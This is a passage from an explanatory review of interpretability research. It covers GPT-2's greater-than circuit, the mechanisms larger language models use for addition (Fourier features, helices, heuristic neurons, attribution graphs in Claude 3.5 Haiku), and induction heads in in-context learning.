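In the test that gave the 72.7% result, each head still received everything that earlier layers normally supply. In an appendix, the researchers trace the circuit back to the tokens by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which process the start year at its own position. The score falls only slightly, to 71.5%. These added components store the kind of intermediate result at that position that pre-caching or circuit sharing could produce, although the study did not look at training.

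Even this longer circuit is incomplete, because the researchers gave the heads' queries normal inputs throughout. They also found that the heads attend less strongly to the start year when it is 01, so the 01 prompt changes the heads' attention as well as the information they read.

### How neurons compare numbers in sum

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. Each has an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed list of scores that it adds to the logits in proportion to that activation. Ignoring layer normalisation, the direct contribution of MLP 10 to the logit of end year $y$ is

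$$\sum_j a_j(YY)\, u_{j,y}$$

where $a_j(YY)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for a given start year and $u_{j,y}$ is its fixed score for $y$. If we write out the contribution of one neuron as a table, with a row for each start year and a column for each end year, every row has the same shape and only its scale varies. A table for greater-than needs a step that moves one place to the right in each row. No single neuron can produce that.

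If the only possible end years were 20, 40 and 60, two neurons would be enough for GPT-2 to choose one later than the start year. Neuron A activates when the start year is 30 or later and lowers the logit of 20. Neuron B activates only when the start year is 50 and lowers the logit of 40.

| Start year | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total added to 20, 40, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | inactive | inactive | 0, 0, 0 |
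| 30 | active | inactive | −2, 0, 0 |
| 50 | active | active | −2, −2, 0 |

The total lowers the scores of exactly the years that are too early. The real neurons are less regular. Hanna and colleagues path patched all 3,072 and found that most had almost no effect. Of the ten that mattered most, one raises the scores of late years whatever the start year. Another lowers every year's score when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few answers are valid. The sum of these ten gives a rough version of greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

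In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) looked for a simpler description of MLP 10 by replacing it with a transcoder. This is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using many features, most of which are inactive on any given input. They ran 100 versions of the war prompt, one for each two-digit start year. The most important features activate on start years in a certain range and make the years that follow more likely. These features receive the start year through head 9.1, which agrees with the original analysis.

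A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to do as well. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers included the 24th feature, which raises all years about equally, and the full transcoder never quite matched the real MLP. The description by ranges therefore only approximates what MLP 10 computes.

### Numbers in order, but to what effect?

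Hanna and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 represents the start year, using principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the input to MLP 8 along the two directions in which it varies most. The start years lay in order, increasing clockwise. The output of head 7.10, which is part of the circuit, showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, showed no order. Even the embeddings of the two-digit tokens were mostly in order, except that 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster.

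The MLPs don't seem to compare years by reading off a position on this curve, since performance barely changed when the researchers removed the PCA directions. They also erased the start year from the outputs of the heads using LEACE, a method that removes information about a property so that no linear probe can recover it. The probability difference was still 64.7%, compared with 81.7% before.

The erasure lowered performance by 17 points, so this information may play some part, but most of the performance remained. Because an MLP is not linear, it could use traces of the year that a linear method can neither detect nor remove. The year might also reach the MLPs by routes that the erasure did not cover. In either case, the plot alone does not explain the comparison. This is an example of the weakness of probing described earlier.

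The causal evidence is better for a later model than for GPT-2. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a large language model compares two numbers in its prompt. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction, with a different direction at each position. It copies information about the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations. MLP neurons then make local comparisons, each covering certain ranges of numbers. Interventions showed that a single direction controls the outcome. The local comparisons resemble the range features in GPT-2, but GPT-2 is given only one of the two numbers and must produce the other.

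### New wordings, and prompts that set it off wrongly

If the circuit performs greater-than in general, it should work outside the sentence in which the researchers found it. Hanna and colleagues tried eight other kinds of prompt that, like the original, end with a number missing its last two digits. The table shows the percentage of GPT-2's performance that remained when only the listed connections had normal input.

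| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | later years (correct) | recovers 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good, from 17YY dollars to 17 | higher numbers (correct) | recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | later years (correct) | recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with added parts |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | years on both sides of YY | other parts do the work |
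| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | misses 05, often gives YY + 1 | other parts do the work |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | repeats YY | other parts do the work |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | later years (wrong) | recovers over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | higher numbers (wrong) | recovers over 90% |

(For the price prompts, the appendix of the paper gives a figure above 90% instead of 88.9%.)

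The same computation produces the right answers in the first two rows and the wrong answers in the last two. Patching parts of the circuit with the 01 prompt improved GPT-2's answers on the reversed and BC prompts because it weakened the computation that was producing the wrong answers. GPT-2 failed in the opposite way on "17YY is smaller than 17". The circuit could have supplied a valid answer, but GPT-2 used a different set of heads and MLPs and repeated the number it had just read.

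The paper reports no forecast of these results, so strictly none of them was predicted, but some are better tests than others. The researchers ran the year-span circuit unchanged on the "started and ended" and price prompts, and it worked on both, though it could have failed. This success is less surprising because they had already looked at which parts mattered on these prompts and seen a similar pattern. On the number sequence, the original circuit recovered only 67.8%. The researchers then searched for what was missing and added MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11, which raised the figure to 90.3%. Because the expanded circuit was fitted to the sequence prompts, its score is little evidence of how well the original one transfers.

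These failures were found by observation, and nobody had inferred from the circuit that BC dates would activate it or that "smaller than" would not. Probably nobody could have, because the analysis covers what happens once the heads attend to the start year, but not the queries that help determine whether they do. Someone who knew the circuit could predict what GPT-2 would answer on a BC prompt if the circuit became active, but not whether it would become active.

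GPT-2 may simply be biased towards larger numbers. When Hanna and colleagues gave it short sequences of years in random order, it mostly continued with a year later than the last one, and the same circuit produced this behavior. The bias weakened as the sequences got longer, and with 20 years GPT-2 chose earlier and later years about equally often.

Other studies of GPT-2 suggest where such a preference could come from. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues lists of numbers and gives a central role to head 9.1, which also belongs to the greater-than circuit. This head's "successor score", which measures how often its output favours the next number, was 87% on numerals from 1 to 97, compared with an average of about 3% over all heads. Its output often favoured numbers higher than the next one as well. The same study describes head 7.11, one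 of the heads that Hanna and colleagues had to add for the number sequence, as a detector of sequences, which independently supports their choice.

*Successor Heads* (2023) reports heads of this kind in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, along with a "greater-than bias", a tendency to predict numbers above those in the prompt. A head that promotes higher numbers whenever a number appears would do so even if "BC" follows. That would explain the misfires, but it remains a conjecture until someone patches head 9.1 alone on the BC and reversed prompts. It also would not explain why the circuit is inactive on "smaller than".

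### Is it a lookup table?

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation. They also raise the main objection to crediting GPT-2 with more general ability. The heads might bring the start year to the MLPs, which might then raise the probability of whichever years they have memorised as coming after it. The circuit would then be a lookup table, and GPT-2 would have learned when to use it without learning to compare numbers.

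GPT-2's correct answers don't show whether it runs a comparison algorithm or uses a stored table of which numbers are larger, because both would give the same output for all hundred two-digit numbers. The researchers argue for the table because they could not show that the ordered representations cause the behaviour, and because GPT-2 cannot handle related operations such as less-than. A model with a general grasp of order should be able to do both greater-than and less-than.

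They argue against plain memorisation by pointing out that GPT-2 has to recognise that a prompt calls for a larger number, find the number to compare with, and activate the right components. The same few components handle prompts about wars, pilgrimages and the prices of watches, in seven different centuries. A table that works for all of these is not a store of sentences from the training text. By the definition used earlier, an answer is memorised if it is tied to a particular training input, and entries shared by so many inputs do not fit that definition well.

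The misfires are neutral between the table and an algorithm for comparing numbers, since even a perfect algorithm would give the wrong answer if the model applied it to BC dates. They are evidence about how GPT-2 selects an operation, and both mechanisms would need the same selection. The failure on less-than is only slightly more informative. MLPs 9 to 11 directly raise the logits of later years, and the circuit produces no separate result, such as "this number is larger", that another task could use. The circuit therefore would not help with less-than even if it did compute the order of the numbers.

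The range features that Dunefsky and colleagues found are evidence against a table with a separate entry for every start year, because a few features together cover many years. We would expect such features from either a compressed table or a comparison built from thresholds, like the two neurons in the example above. With so few possible inputs, these two descriptions may differ in little more than how much the table is compressed.

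"Between memorisation and generalisation" is therefore a fair summary of the evidence, but a weak claim. The study did not examine GPT-2's training data, so we don't know which pairs of start and end years the model had seen. A more decisive experiment would be to train a small model on text that lacks some pairs, then test it on those pairs. If the circuit completed them correctly, something other than stored pairs would have to explain it.

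### Later checks on the circuit

The most systematic re-examination of the greater-than circuit is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), which uses statistical tests based on three conditions it sets for an ideal circuit. The circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. When the circuit is disabled, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the original model's. Every connection in the circuit should make more difference than a randomly added one. The greater-than circuit failed all three tests, but it matched the full model more closely than random circuits did, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections.

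On the third condition, the circuit imitated the model equally well after they removed about half of its connections. The circuit that Hanna and colleagues published is therefore larger than it needs to be. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also suggests this. Its method treats a connection at the "32" and the same connection at the end of the prompt as separate, so it can keep one and drop the other. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those found by a method that ignores position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

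Shi and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the −36.6%. As in the original study, they disabled parts of the model by feeding them values from a prompt whose start year ends in 01. Disabling the circuit this way did more damage than disabling the entire model, which includes the circuit, so the damage cannot reflect the circuit's importance alone. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead, so the size of the drop depends partly on the 01 prompt.

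Automated searches have found different sets of heads, which raises doubts about the original list. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a set that reached a probability difference of 76.1% with all the MLPs left in place, compared with 76.8% for the original heads under the same conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports another set that roughly matched the full model's probability difference and exceeded its cutoff sharpness, though some of the set's later heads appeared not to help with the task. If different sets of heads perform about equally well, several heads probably carry the same information, and no single set is the only circuit for the task.

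A single head may also have more than one function. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights of heads 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 into directions. Several directions contribute to where heads 5.5 and 9.1 attend, while one direction stands out in head 6.9.

Later work supports the account of what the attention heads and MLPs each do better than it supports the exact list of components. Dunefsky and colleagues confirmed with a different method that head 9.1 supplies the year and that MLP 10 turns it into a preference for later years. The contextual-decomposition comparison does not challenge this, because it kept every MLP and tested only which heads were needed.

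Larger models have the ability too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion parameters or more, and their top answer was valid on 99.6% of prompts. It lists the heads in each model that attend most selectively from the end of the prompt to the start year. This attention pattern makes a head a candidate but does not show that the task depends on it.

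Tigges and colleagues studied greater-than in the Pythia models, a family trained on the same data at different sizes. Using path patching, they confirmed that successor heads and induction heads (which continue repeated patterns) take part in the task. But they used a different task, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, to check whether a whole algorithm stays the same through training and across sizes. For greater-than, they showed that the ability and some types of head recur in other models, but not that those models go through the same steps as GPT-2.

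## How do larger models add numbers?

GPT-2 may compare years using a lookup table, which would need only one entry for each of a hundred start years. Addition is harder to store this way because there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, each with a single right answer. Researchers have described how larger models add in terms of waves, a rotating helix, a collection of narrow rules, and two parallel paths. Much of the apparent conflict between these descriptions comes from researchers measuring different parts of the computation.

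### Numbers as angles

Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so a network can represent them as positions on a clock face with ten hours. Each step of one is 36°, and full turns don't count. The number 36 lies at 216°, the position of 6, and 59 lies at 324°, the position of 9. The two angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after removing a full turn. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

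A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, and combine two angles with the usual identities:

$$\cos(216° + 324°) = (-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$$

The matching formula for the sine gives 0, and the angle with cosine −1 and sine 0 is 180°. The pair of values $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ is a Fourier feature of the number $n$ with period $T$. A feature with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 gives the last digit. But the period-10 feature is the same for 85, 95 and 105, so the network also needs a measure of size, such as a feature with a much longer period or one that grows with the number.

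### Fast and slow waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of feature in GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, so addition is not strictly an incidental capability in this model. Using the logit lens, they saw that between layers 20 and 30 (of 48) the model's top prediction was often within 10 of the answer but rarely exact, and that later layers corrected it. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured every even number, because 108 is even, while most MLPs favoured numbers near 108.

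They then removed either the long-period or the short-period components from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs, or both. Accuracy was 99.7% when nothing was removed.

| Outputs changed | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. With the long-period components removed from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. With the short-period components removed from attention, they were off by less than 6.

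The short-period features came from pre-training. GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights did not develop them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54.0% from random weights, but it reached 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the pre-trained number embeddings and started everything else from random weights. Pre-training on ordinary text had evidently given the model a representation of numbers that makes addition easy to learn.

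*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that tokenisation affects how models trained from scratch learn to add. If a tokeniser splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, the last block of 12,700 + 5,600 is 700 + 600 with the thousand dropped, or 300. A network trained on such sums has to learn addition modulo 1000, and it develops circular representations. When every sum fits into one token, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, several strategies work, and the choice of optimiser affects which one the network learns. The absence of waves in their model trained from scratch may therefore be due as much to the tokens as to the lack of pre-training.

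### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. On all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They propose that each model represents a number $n$ by nine values: $n$ itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this structure a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle traces a helix.

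To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers patched the residual stream at the first number with values computed from the helix formula alone. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Patching with only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data.

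In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring the helices of both numbers to the "=" sign. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers described in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. They suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the one above, but could not isolate that step. The helix of the sum fitted Llama less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

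GPT-J also represents numbers along a line, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997). When they added numbers using positions on this line, they got less than 20% of answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers on the line are so close together that a little noise changes the answer. A circle with ten positions is less sensitive to noise because the positions are well separated.

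### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, but reached a different conclusion. They examined individual neurons and found that about 200 in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do most of its arithmetic.

Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as being even. No single neuron computes 158, but their small contributions together make it the top answer, much as the neurons in GPT-2's MLP 10 jointly perform the greater-than comparison. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm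 nor a memory of individual sums.

The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons by type of rule. Disabling the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Some accuracy remained because several types of rule support each answer. However, the researchers devised the types by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that people may see categories that the model does not use.

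### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading to one output token on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first directly adds to the second, calculated as the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.

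Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers build the graph from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLPs. It works like the transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues used on GPT-2, except that each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The replacement model does not explain attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph shows what information reached the "=" sign but not why the attention heads moved it there. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error nodes, which the researchers cannot interpret. They then prune the graph and group the remaining features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the behaviour explained. *On the Biology of a Large Language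 Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, estimates that graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model.

For "36+59=", the graph shows two main paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
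- **Exact last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. If the estimate were 89 instead, the closest would be 85, so this mechanism should produce errors of exactly ten. Neither path carries a one the way people do on paper. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

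The architecture requires something like a feature reserved for 6 and 9, even though such a feature looks wasteful. A feature activates when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature received an input from each digit and activated for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which equal 5. It would also activate for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't equal 5, because those sums use the same four inputs. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues call the features that provide it lookup table features.

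Their interventions mostly matched the graph. When they suppressed the feature for the 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into such figures. Suppressing the approximate-size features did not change the last-digit path.

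### Journal citations and calendar months

Lindsey and colleagues then looked through ordinary text for other places where the feature for 6 and 9 activates. In a table of astronomical measurements, it activates where a period that begins at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes must end at minute 45. In a business table, it activates where a column of costs rises by about nine thousand dollars, from $26,880 to $35,820.

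The most surprising case is one in which the model has to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model's attribution graph contains five of the features that it uses for plain sums, along with features for when the journal was founded.

Interventions confirmed the feature's role only in the citation. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model adds the last digits. For the two tables, the evidence is that the feature activates where addition would help. The researchers found these contexts by searching rather than by predicting them, although the swap tested a specific prediction. We still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how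 GPT-2 recognises that a prompt calls for its greater-than circuit.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent the months on a circle, and rotating halfway around it would also give the answer. Llama also adds first and then converts when asked about weekdays and hours.

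To show this, they searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the result, and patched only those. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from the August question into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14. Over 60% of these reverse patches gave the expected sum (or, strangely, the sum plus 100), and none gave a month. The researchers could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours with Fourier directions they had found using only plain sums, though they had to amplify those directions tenfold.

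### Do the accounts compete?

These explanations mostly describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule and is also part of a wave with period 10. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that take part in all four of their tasks. The neurons fall into separate groups by period, and each writes to the Fourier directions that match its activation pattern. In Haiku, the path for approximate size corresponds to the long periods, and the path for the last digit corresponds to period 10. Ameisen and colleagues note that their findings agree with the bag of heuristics.

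Zhou and colleagues attribute the modular part of the computation mainly to attention, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama find that MLPs compute the sum. The difference may arise because Zhou and colleagues studied a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Attention may also be passing on digits that MLPs have already computed, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found some late heads in GPT-J do. It is also unclear whether models combine the two numbers with a formula that covers every pair of digits, as the Clock account suggests, or with separate entries, as the lookup table features suggest. As with GPT-2's year comparison, correct answers alone cannot settle this. Whether either method counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition.

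### Longer numbers, other formats and other operations

The studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama used numbers that fit into a single token, which limits what they show about longer numbers. If the components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 worked the same way for larger numbers, models should keep getting the last digit right but start getting the size of the answer wrong, because their estimate of the size must still be within 5 of the answer. If models use a bag of heuristics, their accuracy would probably be less even, depending on which ranges of numbers the neurons cover. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so the helix may not extend past two digits. Models such as Gemma 2 9B, which read one digit at a time, must use additional steps that none of these accounts describes.

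Prompt format affects performance in ways that the accounts do not predict. GPT-J did much better when Kantamneni and Tegmark added "Output ONLY a number" to the prompt, and it could not add at all on Zhou and colleagues' prompts until the researchers included four worked examples. Yet the cases of the citations and the months show that the same mechanism can operate without a plus sign.

This explanation of addition applies only partly to other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their patching test in GPT-J on five more tasks. The table shows how much each replacement raised the correct answer's logit.

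| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works best on addition, subtraction and telling odd from even. On the other three tasks it works less well than directions chosen without any theory, so the model must also use something else for them. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

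Models' errors fit the division into size and last digit. Zhou and colleagues found that the error was a multiple of ten in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of those from Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2, and all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A wave with period 10 and a set of last-digit rules would both leave the last digit intact, so this pattern doesn't favour either account.

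In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. They attribute these errors to the final step from helix to logits, where numbers ten apart all score highly and smaller numbers have a slight advantage. They also tested whether the model was failing to carry. If it were, the answers that were ten too low should come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, but they did not.

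Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that a shortage of relevant neurons did not explain Llama 3 8B's wrong answers. On average, more neurons were relevant to the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the right answer slightly less. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about months wrongly, the error often came after the addition. Patching showed that in 63% of these cases the model had the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", but failed to convert it into a month.

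## What do induction heads tell us about learning from a prompt?

Unlike the circuits for years and sums, which work on numbers, an induction head works on any tokens, including ones that have never appeared together before. For this reason, researchers once proposed it as the main explanation of how language models learn from their prompts.

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". The prompt never names the task, and the model's weights do not change while it reads. The examples alone show that it should supply capitals. This is few-shot in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any improvement in prediction as a model reads further into a text. They compare the average loss at the 50th and the 500th token:

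$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A positive value means the model predicts better with more context. A model can improve on this measure without getting better at tasks like the one about capitals. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads comes from treating these two kinds of improvement as the same.

### How two heads copy a pattern

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs". Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. When the model reaches another "Mrs", the induction circuit works as follows:

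1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends to the token before it and adds the information "preceded by Mrs" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the new "Mrs". The keys at earlier positions contain the information about preceding tokens, so the best match is at "Dursley".
3. The induction head puts most of its attention weight on that position and raises the logit of "Dursley".

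For any tokens A and B, the circuit continues the sequence A B … A with B. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. The same behaviour can be implemented differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that find the position of the earlier A and then shift that position forward by one.

The circuit also produces a characteristic mistake. The passage later mentions Mrs Potter, and Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again.

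Because circuits are hard to read directly in large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first, and it must raise that token's logit. The sequence is random so that the model can't predict it from phrases it remembers from training.

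### The claim of 2022

Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying cannot produce "Cairo", which is not in the prompt. The hypothesis therefore relies on a looser version of the rule, in which a head matches tokens that resemble A and promotes tokens that resemble B.

Some of their evidence was observational. Across 34 models, induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training when the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models, which cannot contain the circuit, showed no such jump. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a head's key could mix the current token with the preceding one, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with this change should show it too, and they did.

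Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, the researchers considered the ablation results only suggestive of how much these heads contribute. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word in the line, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues called their case "preliminary and indirect". The alternative explanation that worried them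 most was that other heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time and account for much of the learning from the prompt.

Other early studies looked for the source of in-context learning in the training text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that in-context learning emerges when items come in bursts and many kinds of item are rare, and that it is stronger when an item's meaning can change. Natural language has all these properties. For example, a surname may appear many times in one news story and rarely elsewhere, so a model gains more by copying it from the story than by memorising it.

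Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, examined pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To detect such pairs, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the later one better. They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy on few-shot tasks fell by a relative 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The drop persisted when they excluded exact repetitions from the detected pairs, so the useful patterns include more than the repetitions a literal induction head can copy. But the models had already learned from unaltered text, and the random endings may have trained them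 to stop using patterns they had learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these pairs help maintain in-context learning than that they first create it.

### Heads that represent the task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads. On a few-shot prompt, the outputs of function-vector heads together form a compact representation of the task, called the function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task on a prompt without useful examples.

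To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's score is

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output, $\bar a$ its average on intact prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the model's output for the correct answer $y$. The score is high if the head alone can restore information about the task.

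The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were in about the same range for function vectors. Ablating induction heads might therefore reduce performance only because some of them also represent the task.

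To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top heads of each type but spared those in the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, both types mattered about equally. When measured by the token-loss difference, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed with size. The 2022 study used that measure and ablated heads in small models, which explains much of its apparent conflict with these accuracy results.

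Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction might be a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism, and suggested testing what happens if induction heads are missing during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion parameters but ignored the loss on every token that completed a two-token sequence from earlier in the text, because the model could have predicted it by copying. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text and remained in the model's input.

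Early in training, at step 5,000, this model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. When the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the figure was 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were ignored. At the end of training, they tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, like the one about capitals.

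| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Model with less pressure to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the same answer as the question | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model had evidently gained some of its accuracy by copying answers already in the prompt. The other model still developed function-vector heads, and they remained causally important. It had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment does not show that the abstract ability can develop without any. The accuracies are also low, and the main results come from one training run per condition. Even so, the results count against the idea that strong copying has to come first.

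### Recognising a task and learning it

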